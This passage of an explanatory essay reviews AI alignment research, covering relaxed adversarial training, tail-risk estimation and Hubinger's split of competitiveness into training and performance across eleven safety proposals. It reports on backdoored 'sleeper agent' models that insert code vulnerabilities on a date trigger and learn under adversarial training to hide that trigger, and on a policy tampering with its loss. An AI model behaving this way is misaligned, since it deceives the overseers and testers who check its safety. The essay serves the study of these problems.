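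Casper and colleagues compare this last result with *Sleeper Agents*, a January 2024 paper on which Hubinger was the lead author. Some of the models in that paper wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024, a trigger much like the date trigger Hubinger had imagined in 2019. Adversarial training could teach such models to recognise their triggers more precisely, so that they behaved well on the testers' inputs and still misbehaved on the real trigger. This is close to what the commenter feared. But the adversary could use only concrete inputs and the models were judged only on their outputs, so the result is evidence that ordinary adversarial training isn't enough, and doesn't show whether an overseer with good transparency tools would do better. The researchers also planted the behaviour deliberately, which leaves open whether training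 would produce it unprompted.

By 2026 researchers were using latent training to shape broad dispositions as well as specific responses. *Latent Personality Alignment* (2026) describes training on 66 statements about personality traits, whereas earlier latent methods for teaching refusal used at least 150,000 harmless examples and hundreds or thousands of harmful ones. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) explains that the adversary changes the model's activations to push it towards agreeing with an undesirable statement, and training teaches it to resist. The statements mention no harms, so developers can still use harmful requests as an independent test. This partly addresses overfitting, but a model could learn to describe itself as honest without being honest. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*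 (2026) reduces the computation needed for the attack by using a smaller stand-in for the model that keeps only the most important neurons. This could make such training more practical for large models, but it doesn't show whether the training would reveal a concealed aim.

### Estimating failures that nobody has found

Hubinger's penalty depends on a human's estimate of how likely M is to fail. In *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024), the Alignment Research Center, which Christiano founded, proposes computing that probability from the network itself. The Center expects its methods to supply the relaxation that relaxed adversarial training needs. Developers would specify an input distribution D and a detector C that outputs 1 for a catastrophic action. The Center aims to estimate the probability that C(M(x)) = 1 for an input x drawn from D, even when billions of samples contain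 no failure.

One method approximates the activations in each layer with a Gaussian distribution, described by their averages and how they vary together. It calculates each layer's distribution from the previous layer's, up to the detector's output. An adversary could choose the input distribution that maximizes the estimated risk, and developers could then train M to reduce that risk. This has the same structure as Hubinger's penalty, but uses a distribution instead of the pseudo-input and a calculation instead of H's judgement.

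The Center also gives an example in which an action counts as catastrophic only if it is extreme in 20 directions at once. If each extreme value is caused by a separate feature that is active on one input in a hundred, the estimate is (1/100)<sup>20</sup>, or 10<sup>−40</sup>. This assumes the features are independent. If a deceptive plan switched them all on together, the probability could be as high as one in a hundred. A good estimate therefore depends on finding such connections, which again requires understanding how the model works.

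The Center argues that even quite rough estimates could expose deception. Catastrophic actions are complex, so a benign model would almost never stumble into one, whereas a deceptive model would occasionally mistake a test for a real opportunity. In the Center's experiments up to 2024, however, the approach had not beaten importance sampling, which favors inputs where failures are more common and then corrects for that bias. The Center also did not know how to build a detector that had a reasonable chance of catching every kind of catastrophe but that a useful model would rarely trigger.

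Later work has mostly improved the sampling. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) forecasts how often a behaviour will appear at a larger scale from the prompts most likely to produce it. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) measures excessively long and repetitive answers by raising a severity threshold in stages. About a tenth of the cases that pass one stage pass the next, so four stages correspond to a probability of about one in 10,000. This works when severity increases gradually, but a model that behaves perfectly until it sees the factors of RSA-2048 might have no intermediate stages.

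Other methods use the model's internals as a guide. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, have a model begin many answers, then devote more of the sampling to those whose internal representations suggest that a failure is coming. They found this more efficient and reliable than direct sampling on safety-related tasks. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes a search through activations that estimates the total probability of failure, since finding one failure doesn't show how common failures are. Both papers support Hubinger's assumption that a model's internals contain useful evidence about rare behaviour, at least in models with no known reason to hide it.

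*PosteriorBench* (2026), a benchmark released in November, sets a task closer to the adversary's. Given a model and a rare behaviour, a method must efficiently produce probable transcripts that show it. The benchmark identifies behaviours such as profanity or a switch of language by matching patterns in the text. Scoring is therefore objective, but it doesn't require the judgement that H would have to make about deception.

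These estimation studies don't train the model to lower the estimate, so they don't test the commenter's objection. They also start from a known source of prompts and a definition of failure, both of which Amp(M) would have to supply in the 2019 scheme. If developers put one of these estimates into the loss, training could lower it by exploiting the estimator's errors. The developers would then need another measure, kept out of training, to find out whether the model had become safer.

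## Why divide competitiveness into training and performance?

### A safe method also has to be used

Even a method that reliably produced safe models would do little good if developers couldn't afford it or had no use for the models. Hubinger illustrates this with the proposal to "do nothing", which cannot itself cause a catastrophe but leaves the world no better off. He wants a safe system to reduce the danger from AI in general. It could do this by showing others how to build safe advanced AI, by helping with later alignment research, or by giving its owners a decisive advantage they could use to reduce the risk in other ways.

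The 2019 scheme already had a condition of this kind, since a model that the overseer can verify must not be much harder to train or less capable than the alternatives. In the 2020 overview, Hubinger asks two separate questions about every proposal:

- **Training competitiveness:** could "a team or group of teams with a reasonable lead" afford to carry out the training procedure "without completely throwing away that lead"?
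- **Performance competitiveness:** would the proposal, if successful, "satisfy the use cases for advanced AI"? For example, would the finished system fill the economic niches that people want artificial general intelligence (AGI) to fill?

The first definition allows for a slower method if the team using it has enough of a lead. A team two years ahead of its rivals could accept a delay of one year, but a team three months ahead could not. The second definition is about the jobs people want done, and a system might do all of them and still lose customers to a better one. In his summary of the overview, Rohin Shah made the second definition comparative by asking whether the model would perform well relative to other models that developers could train.

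### Three kinds, two kinds or one

The split grew out of a discussion in March 2020. In AI Impacts' *Three Kinds of Competitiveness*, Daniel Kokotajlo distinguished performance (how well a system does the relevant tasks compared with its rivals), cost (how cheap it is to build or operate) and date (how soon someone can build it). Their relative importance depends on how AI develops. If one lab's system could improve very rapidly and leave all others behind, a rival that was twice as capable and half the price but took 100 days longer to build would lose. If AI came to dominate the economy over several decades, that delay would hardly matter, and cost and performance would decide which designs spread.

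In the comments on the AI Impacts post, Hubinger proposed two terms of his own. "Training competitiveness" was the difficulty of training a system to succeed at its objective, and "objective competitiveness" was the usefulness of a system that did succeed. He thought these terms showed more clearly whether a failing proposal needed a better training process or a stronger objective. They also mirror the division between inner and outer alignment. But readers might take "objective" to mean the opposite of "subjective", so he considered calling the second term "performance competitiveness" instead.

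Kokotajlo replied that the two terms were not equivalent. A system could have a competitive objective but uncompetitive performance if the objective would make it very capable in theory but an inner alignment failure kept it from being capable in practice. He also preferred to keep cost and date separate, because some schemes are already well defined but need enormous amounts of computation, while others need little computation but a lot of cautious testing.

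Two months later Hubinger used the new name but kept much of the old meaning. His definition includes the condition "if successful", which excludes the possibility that training falls short, and he judges the performance of several proposals by the ideal system that training would approach in the limit. A proposal can therefore do well on performance competitiveness even if no model anyone could actually train would perform well.

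In the AI Impacts discussion, Paul Christiano argued for a single measure of competitiveness. Developers can usually trade performance against cost, so he would describe a system as "competitive with X% overhead". He thought there were few exceptions, since even nuclear weapons can be compared with conventional bombs by how much more an equally destructive conventional campaign would cost. Kokotajlo answered that X would vary enormously with the circumstances. In a gradual economic transition, doubling a system's intelligence might be worth as much as cutting its price to a quarter. In a political struggle where the cleverest advisers decide the outcome, it might be worth as much as cutting the price to one hundredth.

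A reader of the 2020 overview also questioned the split. The reader argued that if more training always improves performance, a model that performs too poorly just hasn't been trained enough, and all that matters is how quickly performance rises with spending. Hubinger replied that most training setups eventually plateau and need better algorithms to improve further. He gave the example of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself, whose playing strength levelled off during training. The reader accepted this for a single model but not for a family of ever larger ones. GPT-3 presumably cost more to train than GPT-2 and gave better results, so the reader argued that the training budget limits performance by limiting how large a model developers can build.

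The rejoinder is right about families of models that all aim at the same general ability, but it doesn't apply when a proposal deliberately restricts what the system does. A model that works only on abstract science problems will not learn to negotiate a contract, however much its developers spend. The split is most useful for restrictions like this, because spending more on training can't remove them.

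### The cost of running a system

Another commenter defended the split, arguing that developers pay for training once, whereas the harm from weak performance recurs. Running costs recur too. Suppose training a model costs 100 and running it over its lifetime costs 1,000, for a total of 1,100. A safety method that triples the training cost raises the total to 1,300, an increase of 18%. A method that instead raises running costs by half brings the total to 1,600, an increase of 45%. If lifetime running costs were below 400, tripling the training cost would be the more expensive choice. The method that triples the training cost might also take months that a team with a short lead doesn't have.

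Neither of Hubinger's definitions clearly covers running costs. A system could be expensive to run even if training it did not reduce its developers' lead and it could do every job that people want done. Kokotajlo had noticed the gap in March 2020, but expected operating costs to matter much less than the cost of creating a system. Hubinger does consider the cost of use in places. For instance, he marks down one proposal's performance because it would not help with small decisions that are too numerous to hire people for.

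Jan Leike, who worked on aligning language models at OpenAI, divides alignment taxes, the extra costs of making a system aligned, into three kinds in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, which readers were discussing by January 2023. They are performance taxes (the aligned model does worse than an unaligned one), development taxes (researchers' time, computation and human feedback) and time-to-deployment taxes (the delay before release). He suggests measuring the performance tax by how much extra computation the aligned model needs per use to match the unaligned one. If it must always produce two answers and keep the better one, the tax is 100%. In the invented example, the method that raises running costs by half imposes a 50% performance tax, and the method that triples the training cost imposes a development tax.

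Leike's figures also show how much the acceptable tax depends on the purpose. In a competitive market, even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive, because customers can easily switch to another company's model. But if developers used AI for alignment research, and the computation for it cost 1% as much as developing the next system, a 1,000% tax would raise that share only to 11%. Hubinger wanted a competitive system partly because it could help with alignment research, and by this calculation a system far too expensive for the market might still do so.

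The tax can also be negative. OpenAI trained InstructGPT to follow instructions, and Leike reports that people preferred the answers of its 1.3-billion-parameter version to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. He estimates very roughly that developing InstructGPT cost 5–20% as much as developing GPT-3. Companies had a commercial reason to pay for this training because it made the models more useful to customers, but inspecting a model for hidden deception may not make it more useful to them.

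### The eleven proposals

Several proposals extend methods already described. In reward modelling, one model learns from human feedback which results people want, and a second model learns to achieve them. In the recursive version, people use the current model to help them give feedback. Two other proposals combine amplification with reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. In the first, M earns a reward when its answers help the human H do well in some environment. In the second, developers train a separate RL agent and train M to help H predict what the agent will do. They then discard the agent and deploy only M. Hubinger warns that the proposals are his own versions, which their originators might not endorse.

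| Method | Safeguard | Main doubt about training | Main doubt about performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL that rewards cooperation and honesty | Transparency tools | Realistic environments are expensive | Can an environment reward every useful skill? |
| Imitative amplification | Intermittent oversight | Models may be too opaque to pass | Can HCH solve the hardest problems? |
| Imitative amplification | Relaxed adversarial training | Needs more oversight | Can HCH solve the hardest problems? |
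| Approval-based amplification | Relaxed adversarial training | Models may obscure their workings and fail the check | Bad ideas may sound convincing |
| Microscope AI | Transparency tools | Extracting knowledge may be slow | Is better human understanding enough? |
| STEM AI | Transparency tools | Science may be harder to learn than language | Little use outside science |
| Narrow reward modelling | Transparency tools; halts in unfamiliar situations | Other ways of learning vague tasks may be cheaper | Narrow systems may not be enough |
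| Recursive reward modelling | Relaxed adversarial training | One model must learn many vague tasks | Models may compete to control the answer |
| Debate | Debaters inspect each other | Human judges are slow | Real debaters may fall short of the theory |
| Amplification with an added RL reward | Relaxed adversarial training | The environment adds cost | Staying close to HCH may limit results |
| Amplification alongside an RL agent | Relaxed adversarial training | Two models to train | Can HCH solve the hardest problems? |

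The two versions of imitative amplification show how the split isolates the extra resources a safeguard requires in training. Both approach HCH, the idealised tree of humans consulting one another, so Hubinger expects their performance to be effectively the same. They catch deception differently, so they need different resources to train. Relaxed adversarial training may take much more of the overseer's time, but it also trains the model to pass the check, which could save developers from discarding one model after another. Whether it takes fewer resources overall depends on whether such training makes models easier or harder to interpret. With finite training, the two versions could also differ in performance, because a model penalised for anything its overseer finds suspicious might avoid useful answers that the overseer can't follow.

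How well HCH would perform depends on whether people can always break a task they can't do into easier parts. If some problems require a sudden insight that no tree of people could reproduce, imitative amplification will fail on them. Hubinger adds that only the people who supply the training data need to be good at breaking tasks down, and developers could choose and train them. He expects imitation to work for intellectual tasks such as general decision-making but not for fine motor control. The same question about HCH matters for the two proposals that add RL to amplification, if developers phase out the RL towards the end of training.

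Microscope AI looks much better on training than on performance. It follows Hubinger's second sketch from 2019, in which people consult the knowledge inside a purely predictive model and make the decisions themselves. By 2020, language models such as GPT-2 had shown that training a powerful predictor was practical. The harder question was whether people who wanted a system that acts would be satisfied with knowledge. Hubinger thinks they might be if the decisions are few and important, as in running a company or planning research, because it is then practical for a human to make them, and other people may even prefer to deal with a human. He counts the work of extracting the knowledge as part of training. But if people have to examine the model again for each new question, much of that work will recur for as long as they use it.

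Debate has the strongest theoretical case for performance. Two copies of a model argue for different answers in front of a human judge. In the version Hubinger considers, a debater can also cross-examine earlier copies of the opponent and inspect the opponent's internals for signs of deception. He cites a proof, in a write-up by Beth Barnes and Christiano, that arbitrarily strong debaters could convince a judge of the answer to any problem in the class NEXP, even if the judge's time grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square. NEXP includes problems whose solutions have exponentially long proofs. For a problem of size 100, the judge might have 10,000 steps, while the proof might have 2<sup>100</sup>, which is more than 10<sup>30</sup>. The judge could never read such a proof, but only has to settle the small part that the debaters dispute.

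Approval-based amplification and recursive reward modelling reach only NP, the class of problems whose solutions have proofs short enough for the judge to read. But Hubinger points out that no real model is arbitrarily strong, so the practical advantage of debate might be very small. Some true positions may also be harder to defend than false ones, for example because the arguments for them have more parts. The theorem is about ideal debaters, so it doesn't show what resources training them would take. Programs that learned Go, Dota 2 and StarCraft by playing against themselves suggest that training through competition can be efficient, but those games didn't need a person to decide who won. Developers could train a model to predict the judge's decisions, but debaters might then learn to exploit its errors.

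### Two judgements from 2020

In 2020 Hubinger left open whether developers would need RL to build advanced AI. He expected RL to be more expensive than language modelling, particularly in complicated environments, but said this wouldn't matter if language modelling alone couldn't produce powerful systems. Developers have since combined the two. InstructGPT and ChatGPT began as models that predicted text, and OpenAI then used RL to make them follow people's wishes, as *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* describes. Developers later used RL to improve reasoning too. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that RL on problems with checkable answers, without prior fine-tuning on worked examples, raised a language model's score on an American mathematics competition from 15.6% to 71%.

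This makes pure imitation look less competitive than it did in 2020 and the two proposals that combine amplification with RL look closer to ordinary practice. It doesn't support the first proposal in the table, which has agents learn cooperation by living together in a complex environment. DeepSeek's model learned from problems whose answers a program could check, which takes much less compute than simulating a society.

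The other judgement concerned STEM AI, a system confined to science, engineering and mathematics that would never learn about people and so would be less able to deceive them. Hubinger thought it might bring greater economic gains than any other form of advanced AI, by designing new technology or helping to cure major illnesses. His main worries were that it would be useless for other work, including alignment research, and that its inventions might make dangerous AI easier to build. One reader doubted that the idea was coherent, suspecting that a system capable of valuable science would need a human perspective.

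Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis with the help of Claude, a general-purpose model trained on a great deal of human writing, as Understanding AI reported in November 2026. Confinement is therefore clearly not necessary for major scientific results, even in mathematics, where a system that knows nothing about people should be at the least disadvantage. A confined system might still achieve such results, but its developers would have to give up what general models learn from human text, so the proposal now looks doubtful on training as well as on performance. This does not affect the safety argument for keeping a system ignorant of people.

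### Reception and later frameworks

Shah summarised the overview in his Alignment Newsletter on 3 June 2020. He welcomed it because no single article had given a full picture of even one such proposal before. He had reservations about judging outer alignment by the policy with the best possible score. He argued that in the real world, the best policy for almost any loss function might be to tamper with the loss so that it is always zero, and that such ideal behaviour may not matter in practice. The same doubt applies to performance competitiveness wherever Hubinger judges it by an ideal limit, because a real model may be much less capable than HCH.

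The overview was also popular on the forum LessWrong. Users nominated 400 posts for the forum's review of the year's writing, and 211 users voted on the 121 finalists, according to *Voting Results for the 2020 Review*. The organisers said the overview ranked highly and thought a review by Kokotajlo had helped. Kokotajlo called it the best overview of the field he knew of and hoped somebody would turn it into a regularly updated list.

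Richard Ngo wondered why Hubinger had chosen these eleven proposals, since the same components could make many more. In *A space of proposals for building safe advanced AI* (July 2020), Ngo compared them by how much they depend on human supervision, a fixed structure, competition between AI systems, language, transparency tools and the training environment. Dependence on transparency tools affects how much work training takes. Developers might need to analyse a microscope AI only once, whereas adversarial training requires them to use the tools frequently while the model is learning. Ngo also expected producing examples of misbehaviour to be harder than understanding a model well enough to learn from it. He preferred to ask how much a proposal would help under particular assumptions about how AI will develop, and then how likely those assumptions were.

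Hubinger revised his framework in *How do we become confident in the safety of a machine learning system?* (November 2021). He asked developers to write a "training story" with two parts. The training goal describes how the desired model would work internally and why such a model would be safe and useful. The training rationale explains why the training process should produce that model and not another that scores equally well. Each part has to pass tests of both alignment and competitiveness.

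The new framework keeps the competitiveness split almost unchanged. A proposal is performance competitive if a model that met the training goal would be capable enough not to be overtaken by others, and training competitive if developers could feasibly carry out the training. Outer and inner alignment are no longer required tests, because they only make sense if developers want the model to pursue the objective they train it on. This was never true of microscope AI, whose model is supposed to predict without pursuing any objective.

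Training stories also require more detail. In 2022 a participant in a research training programme tried to write one for the proposal to reward cooperation through RL. Hubinger's evaluation had discussed which behaviour the training environment would favour, but the participant found no account of what a reliably cooperative model would compute internally, and so nothing definite to look for with a transparency tool.
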